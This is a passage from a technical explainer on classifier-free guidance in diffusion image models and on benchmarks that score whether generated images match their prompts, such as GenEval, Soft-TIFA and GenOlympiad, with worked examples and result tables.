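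Ho and Salimans had another reason to remove the classifier. Classifier guidance changes a picture to raise a classifier's confidence, which is also how adversarial attacks fool classifiers. The usual quality metrics rely on image-recognition networks, so classifier guidance might have been improving the metrics by fooling those networks. Classifier-free guidance produced a similar trade-off without a classifier. The difference between its two separate score estimates is generally not the gradient of any classifier, so an adversarial attack on a classifier cannot explain its gains.

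Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet pictures at 128 × 128 pixels, using 256 sampling steps. The table gives FID and the Inception score, which rises when an image-recognition network classifies each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. In their notation, a guidance strength of zero means no guidance, so their 0.3 is a $w$ of 1.3.

| Guidance scale $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
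|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best with slight guidance. More guidance than that makes individual images more recognisable but makes the set as a whole less like the real images. By $w = 2$, FID is worse than with no guidance, although the Inception score has more than tripled.

Peebles and Xie reported the kind of gain that made guidance standard. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, guidance at $w = 1.5$ improved the FID of their largest model, DiT-XL/2, from 9.62 to 2.27. Precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose from 0.67 to 0.83, while recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates, fell from 0.67 to 0.57. FID still improved because the gain in realism outweighed the loss of variety.

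A perfect conditional model would gain nothing from guidance, because it would already sample from the true distribution at $w = 1$, and any other $w$ would move it away. The improvement in FID must therefore come from compensating for the network's errors, so better networks should need less guidance. Results so far support this. Guidance lowered the FID of the best model in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) from 1.51 to 1.13, a drop of about a quarter, on the same benchmark where it had lowered DiT-XL/2's FID by three quarters.

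### Which distribution do guided samples come from?

At each noise level $t$, the guided score is the score of the product $p_t(x \mid c)^w\, p_t(x)^{1-w}$. But the products at successive noise levels don't generally belong to one diffusion process, so guidance doesn't sample from the sharpened distribution $p(x \mid c)^w\, p(x)^{1-w}$, although many descriptions say it does.

Bradley and Nakkiran show this with an example simple enough to solve exactly. The context $c$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x$ is $c$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The true conditional distribution of $x$ given $c = 0$ has variance 1, and the distribution of $x$ without the context has variance 2. The inverse variance of the sharpened distribution is the sum of these two inverse variances, weighted by $w$ and $1 - w$, so its variance is $2/(w + 1)$, or 0.5 at $w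 = 3$.

Halfway through sampling, $a_t^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are both 0.5. Noising the sharpened distribution to this level gives a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75$. But the guided score, which combines the scores of the two noisy distributions with variances 1 and 1.5, is the score of a distribution with variance 0.6. The sampler therefore pulls the samples in too tightly, and the same happens at every noise level between pure noise and the finished output.

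The noising process in this example keeps the conditional variance at 1 throughout, so with the deterministic sampler at $w = 1$, each sample ends exactly where it started. When $w > 1$, every step moves the sample slightly towards zero, and the whole run multiplies it by $2^{-(w-1)/2}$. At $w = 3$ each starting value is halved, so the variance is 1/4 instead of 1. The random sampler adds fresh noise along the way, and its distribution ends up less narrow.

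| Distribution of $x$ given $c = 0$ | Variance | Variance at $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| True conditional distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Sharpened distribution, the supposed target | $2/(w+1)$ | 0.5 |
| Guided random sampler | $(2 - 2^{2-2w})/(2w-1)$ | 0.39 |
| Guided deterministic sampler | $2^{1-w}$ | 0.25 |

The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, but guidance makes them differ from each other and from the supposed target. For large $w$, the random sampler's variance is about half the target's. Bradley and Nakkiran write that it is about twice the target's, but their formulas give half. All these figures assume exact scores and infinitely small steps, so a better network or more sampling steps would not remove the discrepancy.

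In their other example, the data form two well-separated clusters, one for each label. Sharpening hardly changes the distribution for a given label, because the clusters barely overlap. Guidance does change it, because the clusters merge at high noise levels and the guided score pushes samples away from the other cluster. Both samplers therefore overshoot, and the deterministic sampler also distorts the cluster into a lopsided shape.

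Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact distribution for the deterministic sampler. It is the sharpened distribution multiplied by a correction:

$$p_{\text{guided}}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)^w\, p(x)^{1-w} \exp\!\left(-\frac{w(w-1)}{2} \int g_s^2\, \big\lVert \nabla \log p_s(X_s \mid c) - \nabla \log p_s(X_s) \big\rVert^2 ds \right)$$

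Here $X_s$ is the path that ends at $x$, $g_s^2$ is the rate at which the noising process adds noise at time $s$, and $p_s$ is the noisy distribution at that time. The correction penalises an output according to how much the conditional and unconditional scores disagreed along its path. In the Gaussian example it accounts for the drop in variance from 0.5 to 0.25.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle. The context made four neighbouring points twice as probable as the other six. Since those four are equally probable with and without the context, the sharpened distribution keeps them equal at any $w$. In the guided samples, however, the rarest of the four appeared 0.67 times as often as the most common at $w = 3$, and only 0.1 times as often at $w = 9$. The two at the ends of the group, next to the less probable points, nearly vanished. The formula predicted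 these frequencies to within about 2% in total variation, which is the largest error in the probability of any event.

Guidance suppresses outputs at either end of the group, even though they satisfy the context as well as those in the middle. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same tendency on a two-dimensional grid of data. Guidance removed the stray points that plain sampling produced, but it also crowded the rest towards the centre of each region.

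The fall in recall and the rise in FID under strong guidance occurred in real image models, so the problem is not limited to examples in one or two dimensions, though those examples may exaggerate it. Pavasovic and colleagues analysed two clusters in many dimensions and found that both the overshoot and the loss of spread disappear as the number of dimensions grows without limit. Pictures have thousands of dimensions, but they do not form neat, well-separated Gaussian clusters, so this result may not fully apply to them.

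### The predictor-corrector reading

Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, each guided step of the random sampler is the sum of two moves. The first, the predictor, is a deterministic denoising step for the conditional distribution, without guidance. The second, the corrector, is a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample along a score and adds fresh noise. Repeating Langevin steps long enough at a fixed noise level makes the samples converge to the distribution whose score the steps use.

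Guidance sharpens the corrector's distribution with an exponent of $2w - 1$ instead of $w$, because a stochastic sampler gives the score twice the weight that a deterministic one does. At scale $w$, the stochastic sampler uses $2w$ units of conditional score and $2 - 2w$ of unconditional score. The predictor uses one conditional unit, which leaves $2w - 1$ conditional and $2 - 2w$ unconditional units for the corrector.

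At $w = 3$ the corrector's target distribution therefore has an exponent of 5. In the Gaussian example, that distribution has a variance of 1/3 at the end of sampling. The guided random sampler only gets down to 0.39, because the predictor keeps moving the samples towards a variance of 1 and the corrector makes just one short move per step.

Guided sampling thus alternates between denoising towards the unguided conditional distribution and sharpening the result. Bradley and Nakkiran built a sampler that performs these two operations separately. On Stable Diffusion XL, with strengths set by the theorem, it produced pictures much like those from ordinary guidance. Separating the operations also lets a developer choose the amount of sharpening and the number of corrector steps independently. The theorem does not cover deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise for a corrector to use.

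### What guidance improves on average

Guidance favours samples that fit the context, even though it does not sample from its supposed target distribution. Li and Jiao (2025) proved in *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* that guidance lowers the average of $1/p(c \mid x)$ for almost any data distribution. Earlier proofs covered only special cases such as Gaussian clusters.

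This average depends mostly on the worst samples. Suppose two samples fit the label with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the average of the reciprocals is 5.6. If guidance changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the average falls to 3.1, even though the better sample got worse. The theorem allows guidance to improve bad samples while making good ones worse in this way.

Li and Jiao ran 20 trials for each of the 1,000 classes in a pretrained ImageNet model and used an image classifier to estimate how well each sample fitted its class. The average fit improved as they increased the guidance. But at every strength below $w = 11$, some guided samples fitted their class less well than the unguided samples they were paired with, so turning up the guidance to fix one bad picture may make it worse.

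### Why the samples converge on a typical picture

The Gaussian example has one cluster for each context, but a real prompt allows several different kinds of picture. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved such a case exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. In mode collapse, a model produces only a few of the kinds of output it should.

They represent the conditional distribution as several Gaussian clusters of the same shape, all at the same distance from a central point, and the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian centered at that point. They give the unconditional distribution the simpler shape, even though it covers everything the model can draw, because unconditional networks produce much worse pictures than conditional ones, so in practice the unconditional prediction behaves like a coarse blur.

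With cluster means $\mu_k$ around the centre $\bar\mu$, cluster probabilities $\pi_k$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the deterministic sampler produces

$$p_w(x \mid c) = W(x) \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(x;\ \bar\mu + w(\mu_k - \bar\mu),\ w\Sigma\big)$$

In the sum, guidance moves each cluster $w$ times as far from the centre, which magnifies whatever distinguishes that cluster. The factor $W(x)$ concentrates the samples, because it is largest at the output the sampler reaches from zero starting noise and falls off for outputs that come from larger starting noise.

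One of their examples has two equally likely clusters, at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. At $w = 3$ the sum has clusters at −9 and 9, each with variance 3. Zero noise leads to 0 by symmetry, so $W$ favours the inner side of each cluster. Solving their formula for the upper cluster puts the middle half of its samples between about 7.2 and 9.0, compared with 2.3 and 3.7 in the true distribution. The samples lean inwards from 9 but are still much farther from 0 than typical samples from the true cluster.

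Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that $W$ cannot concentrate all the samples at a single point, however strong the guidance, because $W$ acts like a Gaussian whose spread is at least that of an original cluster.

This limit depends on the assumption, which they call unrealistic, that the unconditional distribution has the same covariance as each conditional cluster. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example the unconditional distribution is wider, and the deterministic sampler's variance, $2^{1-w}$, shrinks towards zero as $w$ grows. Real unconditional distributions are probably wider too, so the proof does not establish how far a real model's samples collapse.

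They checked the predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a nine-billion-parameter model from the FLUX.2 family, and diffusion transformers they trained on ImageNet. For each of four prompts or four classes, they generated 10,000 pictures at each guidance scale up to 12 and grouped the pictures into clusters. Stronger guidance moved the clusters along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. This is limited support, because they defined each direction by where the cluster ended up at $w = 12$. The samples within a cluster also leaned back towards the centre, as the formula predicts, which is stronger evidence.

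The most direct test used prompts that leave a choice between two options, such as whether an animal faces left or right. To predict which option guidance would favour, Pfrommer and colleagues generated a picture from noise with its coarse structure removed, since that structure determines the layout. They removed only the coarse structure because starting from exactly zero noise gave pictures full of artefacts. A vision-language model then labelled 512 pictures per prompt at each guidance scale $w$. The share with the predicted option rose with $w$, but some pictures still showed the other option at $w = 12$.

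Turning up the guidance makes one option more common among the samples, even though the prompts give no reason to prefer it. For example, a user who asks for a fox in profile gets more foxes facing the same way. The main plot of this result shows only the five prompts with the largest increases, so typical increases are smaller.

A guided model has to run its network twice at every step, so developers often train a second network to imitate it in a single pass. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that this second network inherits the guided model's skew toward one option.

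### Guiding with a weaker version of the same model

The unconditional model has two roles in ordinary guidance. It doesn't receive the context, so the difference between its prediction and the conditional model's contains what the context adds. It is also the poorer model, so the difference contains some of what separates good predictions from bad ones. Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps only the second role. It replaces the unconditional model with a weaker version of the conditional model, such as a smaller network, that receives the same context.

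The Gaussian example shows why this can help. If the main model learned a variance of $v$ and the reference a variance of $u$, the deterministic sampler produces a variance of $v^w u^{1-w}$. Suppose the true variance is 1, the main model learned 1.1, and the weaker reference made the same error more severely and learned 1.21. At $w = 2$ the result is $1.1^2 / 1.21 = 1$, which matches the true variance. At $w = 3$ it is 0.91, which is too narrow.

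The method works to the extent that the weaker model makes larger versions of the stronger model's mistakes. If the weaker model had learned a variance of 0.9 instead, guidance at $w = 2$ would raise the variance from 1.1 to 1.34. If both models were perfect, their predictions would be equal and guidance would have no effect at any scale. Ordinary guidance distorts the samples even with perfect networks, because the context changes the distribution.

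Autoguidance does not rule out mode collapse. Pfrommer and colleagues intend their analysis to cover autoguidance, treating the weak conditional model as the coarse single Gaussian, and the formula then predicts the same magnification and concentration. Autoguidance strengthens the effect of the context only indirectly, to the extent that the weaker model follows the context less well.

### Changing the strength during sampling

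The effect of guidance depends on the noise level. For the die, the first estimate from pure noise is 3.5 without the context and 5 with it, whatever the noise values. At $w = 3$ the guided estimate is 8, so guidance pushes every sample in the same direction by the same amount. Near the end of sampling, if the noisy value is close to 5, both estimates are 5 and guidance has no effect. The push depends on the individual sample only at the noise levels in between.

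Interval guidance uses a scale above 1 only at middle noise levels, and $w = 1$ before and after. This avoids steering all the samples together at the start, when an image model determines the layout and main colours.

Jiang and Ma's formula gives a more detailed reason to vary the scale. Each moment contributes to the distortion in proportion to $w - 1$ and to the rate at which the process adds noise. In the standard schedule, that rate is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end. A constant $w$ therefore has most of its effect early in sampling, which encourages repeated layouts and excessive colour.

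They designed a schedule to correct this imbalance. In the notation used here, with $\beta_t$ for the noise rate and $\bar w$ for the average scale,

$$w_t = 1 + C\,(\bar w - 1)\,\frac{\sigma_t^2\, a_t}{\beta_t}$$

Dividing by $\beta_t$ evens out the contributions. The factor $a_t$ reduces guidance where the sample is still mostly noise, and $\sigma_t^2$ reduces it near the end, where dividing by a small $\sigma_t$ magnifies the network's errors. The constant $C$ keeps the total amount of guidance the same as with a constant scale. Guidance is then strongest at middle noise levels, much like guidance applied only over an interval. The formula only partly determines this schedule, since the distortion also depends on the shape of the data distribution, which nobody knows for real pictures.

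On the circle of ten points, a version of the schedule produced the four favoured points much more equally often than constant guidance did. At an average guidance scale of 9, the rarest of the four appeared 0.81 times as often as the most common, compared with 0.1 times under constant guidance.

The gains on image models were smaller. Jiang and Ma generated pictures for 1,000 captions with three Stable Diffusion models, using 8 sampling steps. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at average guidance scales of 7 and 23. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption. Variety is roughly the number of distinct pictures among 16 generated from the same prompt. Real photographs have a CLIP score of 30.57 and a saturation of 0.33.

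| Schedule | FID, 7 / 23 | CLIP score, 7 / 23 | Variety, 7 / 23 | Saturation, 7 / 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 67.7 / 82.3 | 31.29 / 30.64 | 5.40 / 5.67 | 0.26 / 0.47 |
| Interval | 70.8 / 110.9 | 30.95 / 29.10 | 5.95 / 6.80 | 0.28 / 0.46 |
| Designed schedule | 67.9 / 74.5 | 31.08 / 31.39 | 5.71 / 5.24 | 0.23 / 0.33 |

The FID values are useful only for comparing the schedules with each other, because 1,000 pictures are too few for a good estimate. This is also partly why the values are far higher than those on ImageNet. At a scale of 7, the designed schedule produced slightly more variety than constant guidance, with almost the same FID and a slightly lower CLIP score. At a scale of 23, it did clearly better on FID, CLIP score and saturation. The designed schedule mainly reduces the damage from very strong guidance, so it matters little to users who never set the scale that high.

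The comparison puts interval guidance at a disadvantage because Jiang and Ma raised the scale inside the interval to keep the total equal. An average of 7 meant a scale of 11 inside the interval, and an average of 23 meant about 38. A developer who only switched guidance off outside the interval would use less guidance overall. At an average of 3, interval guidance beat constant guidance on both FID and CLIP score, but its samples were slightly less varied.

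The variety scores also become misleading at high scales. Constant guidance scored higher for variety at a scale of 23 than at 7, and interval guidance scored highest of all. Both methods got these high scores in the runs where their pictures were worst. Jiang and Ma attribute this to distorted colours and broken shapes, which make pictures differ without adding real variety.

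## Do generated images match their prompts?

The best image models now follow short prompts about one or two objects more than nine times out of ten. When a prompt makes many demands, they meet all of them in at most about a third of images. Most published figures of this kind come from automatic checkers, and one of the most popular has had errors far larger than the gains that papers report.

### Scoring a picture against its prompt

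The CLIP score, which the guidance experiments used, is the simplest automatic check. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into one vector each, and the score measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The score is a poor measure of whether a picture is correct. In Jiang and Ma's tests, even very strongly guided pictures could score higher than real photographs.

CLIP scores also depend little on word order. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". In the Winoground test, a scorer has to match two pictures with two similar captions. CLIP got every match right 7.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

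A second approach uses an object detector to check the image. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has 553 prompts written from templates, such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", covering six tasks: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. The detector finds and outlines the objects in each image, and a program counts them and compares the positions of their centres. For colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose among the colour names. An image passes only if every element the prompt asks for is right.

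GenEval's judgments matched those of human annotators 83% of the time on 1,200 images, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Its known weaknesses at release included objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art.

A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and produces text, can check any prompt, while a detector can check only the kinds of object it can recognize. Lin, Pathak and colleagues proposed VQAScore, which uses a single question: "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes".

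*TIFA* (2023) uses a language model to turn the prompt into multiple-choice questions with known answers. A vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right. The wrong answers show where the picture doesn't match the prompt. But splitting a prompt into questions can destroy its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", a later method of this type produced the question "is the someone happy?"

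Soft-TIFA, from Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combines the two ideas. It builds its questions from templates, one for each element of the prompt, so it cannot skip any. For each question $i$ it records $p_i$, the probability that the vision-language model gives to the correct answer, and then averages the $N$ probabilities in two ways:

$$S_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{GM}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

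Suppose a picture for "three pink pigs" shows four pink pigs, and the probabilities that each part of the prompt is correct are 0.99 for the pigs, 0.95 for pink and 0.10 for three. The arithmetic mean is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.45. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate how often whole prompts come out right, because one clear failure lowers it more. Its value here is still too high, since a person would mark this picture wrong. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean averaged 44.6 out of 100 on prompts where people judged 31.0% of the pictures fully correct.

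Kamath and colleagues measured how often each scorer rates a correct image above an incorrect one. When all three used the same vision-language model, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean did so 94.5% of the time, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. Soft-TIFA scored images far too low on verbs such as "chasing", averaging 31.4 where people averaged 65.0.

That ranking depends on the test. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also ran the competing scorers on one vision-language model and compared their scores with human ratings. VQAScore, which uses a single question, did better on two collections of rated pictures, and Soft-TIFA, which uses many, did better on a third.

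Many question-based scorers fail when a prompt says what should be absent. For "a street with no cars", a natural question is "Are there cars?", and the answer for a correct picture is "no". Soft-TIFA and similar methods always treat "yes" as the right answer, so they penalise the correct picture. On a multiple-choice test with many negated captions, Soft-TIFA's rule was right only 19% of the time, which is worse than chance.

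DEPICT asks the vision-language model each question twice, once with the picture and once with only the caption, and gives a higher score when the answers agree. If $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities of "yes" from the picture and the caption, and $\bar p_v$ and $\bar p_t$ are the corresponding probabilities of "no", the question's score is $p_v p_t + \bar p_v \bar p_t$. With this rule, accuracy rose from 19% to 88%.

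Automatic scorers still agree only moderately with people on individual pictures. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared such scorers with human ratings on seven collections of pictures. VQAScore's rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.70, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Part of the weakness comes from the vision-language model that VQAScore uses to answer its question about each picture. When Ramos and colleagues replaced only that model with a newer one, VQAScore's correlation on one collection rose from 0.55 to 0.63.

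### Reading a control map back from the picture

When the context is a depth map or an outline, a program can extract the same kind of map from the generated image and compare it with the one the user supplied. *PixelControl* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new control method this way. The method adds trained layers to a locked image model, as ControlNet does, but its image model works directly on pixels rather than on a compressed grid, which can lose thin outlines and small objects.

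They made depth, region and edge maps from 2,000 held-out images, generated a picture from each map and its caption, and then ran the extractor that had made the map on the generated picture. In the table, the depth error is the average error as a fraction of the depth in the map. The F1 scores combine the share of the map's lines that appear in the picture with the share of the picture's lines that appear in the map. A perfect score is 1.

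| Map | Measure | ControlNet | Best other rival | PixelControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Relative error (lower is better) | 0.451 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| Regions | Boundary F1 (higher is better) | 0.356 | 0.506 | 0.697 |
| Edges | Edge F1 (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.552 | 0.712 |

Users had rated ControlNet highly for following sketches faithfully, but these scores show that the outlines and depths in its images can be quite inaccurate even when the overall layout looks right.

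The comparison probably exaggerates PixelControl's lead, for two reasons. PixelControl's training included a penalty based on a map extracted from the generated picture, which is very close to what the test measures. ControlNet dates from 2023 and was never trained on maps from these newer extractors.

General image editors can follow a depth map without a control branch. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) describes giving the map to an editor as an ordinary picture, with a written instruction to draw the matching scene. A Qwen model tested this way followed the maps less closely than the strongest purpose-built systems.

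Making a controlled model faster can weaken its control. In *FlashControl*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained one-step generators to imitate ControlNet, which worked well over many steps, but their images were blurry or followed the control map poorly. They got better results by first building the control into the main network instead of a side branch.

### How GenEval drifted away from human judgement

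GenEval became a standard test, and papers on new image models often reported gains of two or three points on it. Kamath and colleagues checked it again in December 2025. They used eight models to generate one picture each for all 553 prompts. For the six models trained to work with rewritten, more detailed prompts, they also generated a second set of pictures from such prompts. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 annotations.

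The table gives results for the original prompts. The last column is the score GenEval would give if it was still right about 83% of pictures, as in its first study, and was equally likely to be wrong about good and bad ones. If people judge a share $h$ of the pictures correct, that score is $0.83h + 0.17(1 - h)$.

| Image model | GenEval | People | Checker that is right 83% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
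| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78.4 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human ratings for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. With rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, and at least 94.8% of the images from each of the other three recent models (FLUX.1 dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image). These four models therefore had almost no room left to improve on the test, although their GenEval scores suggested they had plenty.

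Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to the detector having learned from ordinary photographs, while newer models produce other kinds of image. In one example, the detector labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird, probably because its training photographs rarely show toothbrushes in such a place.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation for much of the growing gap. A checker with a fixed error rate would come within four points of every GenEval score in the table. When a model gets half its images wrong, the bad images the checker passes roughly offset the good ones it rejects. A model that gets nearly all its images right leaves few bad ones to pass, so the wrongful rejections lower its score.

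GenEval's detector handles some models' images worse than others. If its error rate were the same for every model, GenEval would still rank them correctly, but it scored Gemini below Bagel by 3.4 points, while people scored Gemini above Bagel by 5.4 points. Kamath and colleagues also found that VQAScore became less accurate on image models released after the vision-language model it relied on, and that Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less.

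### GenEval 2 and the cost of many demands

GenEval 2 has 800 template prompts built from 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and counts from two to seven. Each object, attribute, count or relation is one element, so "three pink pigs" has three elements. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each length from 3 to 10 elements. Kamath and colleagues had people check each element separately in half of the pictures, and counted a prompt as correct only if every element was right.

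Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. If each element is right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, a prompt with $n$ elements is fully right with probability $0.853^n$. That is 62% for three elements and 20% for ten, and the average over lengths 3 to 10 is 38%, close to the 35.8% observed.

Independence here means that a picture with the colour wrong is no more likely than any other to have the count wrong, and the calculation also assumes that every element is equally hard. Neither is quite true. If errors cluster in a few bad pictures, more prompts come out fully right than the formula predicts. If long prompts make each element harder, fewer do. Results by length are available for the original prompts, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of elements right:

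| Elements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent (%) | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Measured (%) | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The formula works well up to six elements but overestimates accuracy beyond that. Each measured figure comes from only 50 pictures, so it could easily be off by five points or more, but the figures for all four of the longest prompt lengths fall below the formula's predictions. This is partly because long prompts must include more of the hard elements. Gemini drew 99% of objects and 91% of attributes correctly, but only about 70% of counts and positions. Long prompts also make new errors possible. Many of the attribute errors came from attaching a colour or material to the wrong object, which cannot happen when there is only one object.

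### GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) is a much harder test, with 801 prompts in nine categories. Many prompts leave the model to work out part of the content. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun.

Each prompt has its own scoring program. The program first checks easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice, and a picture that fails any of them scores zero. For most hard questions, a vision-language model first marks the evidence on the picture, perhaps with a box around each die, and ordinary code then does the counting and adding. On 117 hard questions, the model's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly and 91.5% of the time when it marked the evidence first.

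The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which the image passes every hard question, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. Nano Banana Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, led the image models with 23.9 strict and 40.0 relaxed. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro (15.1 strict) and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 (14.9 strict) effectively tied, since a second run of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2.

A generous marking scheme can make the same model look far better. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) reports a score of 84.8 out of 100 for Nano Banana Pro on 48 prompts, which were also selected for difficulty. The scheme adds weighted points and subtracts penalties for flaws. When a prompt asked for a car-shaped mailbox, another model's picture earned 50 points even though its mailbox was not shaped like a car.

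The table gives strict scores by category. The last three columns are for one language model that rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 and two that drew the pictures by writing code.

| Demand | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, by code | GPT-6 Astra, by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
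| Contradicting common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
| Symbols (circuits, molecules, music) | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| Unstated calculations | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
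| Consistency across the picture | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| All prompts | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

Nano Banana Pro did worse on world knowledge, spatial reasoning and physical consistency than on prompts that contradict common sense, such as one where the football team with the lowest score celebrates its loss. Some unfamiliar combinations are still hard for image models, though. Marjit and colleagues tested 36 models on 1,000 ordinary benchmark prompts and found that even the strongest had difficulty with unusual size relationships.

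The scores are of little help in judging everyday use, because Hu, Bell and Zheng kept only prompts that several image models had failed. They filtered with five models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and acknowledge that this may have lowered those models' scores. The program also leaves out a picture when it cannot mark the evidence reliably, which happens more often with weaker models. Some of those pictures are probably failures, so leaving them out inflates the weaker models' scores.

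### Working out the picture or drawing it

Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score, from 14.9 to 33.0, with no change in marking. The language model can do some of the reasoning in advance. For the dice, it could work out that 16 sixes and 7 fives add up to 131 and put that in the prompt, so the image model would only have to draw them. This is consistent with the jump from 6.5 to 55.8 on prompts with unstated calculations.

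A smaller rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1, so the gain seems to depend on how good the rewriter is.

GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5, higher than any image model. It wrote a web page whose code draws the picture, rather than producing pixels directly. Code can place exactly 23 dice or spell out a sentence exactly, but an automatic judge rated GPT-6 Astra's pictures less attractive, at 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

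GPT-5.6 Sol was tested both as a prompt rewriter for GPT-Image-2.5 and as a model that draws by code, which helps to separate working out a picture from drawing it. Its rewritten prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's score by 18.1 points, to 33.0. When GPT-5.6 Sol drew by code instead, it scored 4.5 points higher, at 37.5, which still left 62.5% of the prompts unsolved.

The main source of error differs by category. For unstated calculations, the errors came mostly from working out the answer, because rewriting fixed most of them and code did no better. For spatial reasoning, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 12.5 with rewriting and 18.4 without it. Drawing by code reached 28.2, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in turning a description into a correct layout. Both changes improved the scores for symbols.

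This split is rough. The language models that wrote code also had internet access, which may explain part of their lead on world knowledge. The prompts were filtered to keep tasks that image models had failed, without testing code on them, so the advantage of drawing by code is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. The unsolved 62.5% cannot be assigned to either cause, since a picture can fail because the language model planned it wrongly or because code is poorly suited to drawing realistic scenes.

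GenEval 2 tests drawing more directly, because its prompts state every element and require no calculation. Even there, rewriting the prompts raised the share drawn fully correctly from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1 dev and from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, though only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini. The developers had trained these models on detailed rewritten prompts, so longer descriptions may help because they resemble the training prompts. Most of the remaining failures must come from misreading the prompt or drawing it incorrectly.

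Rewriting can also narrow the spread of the pictures. If $q(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the rewriter turns the prompt $c$ into the longer prompt $r$, the whole system samples from

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_r q(r \mid c)\, p(x \mid r)$$

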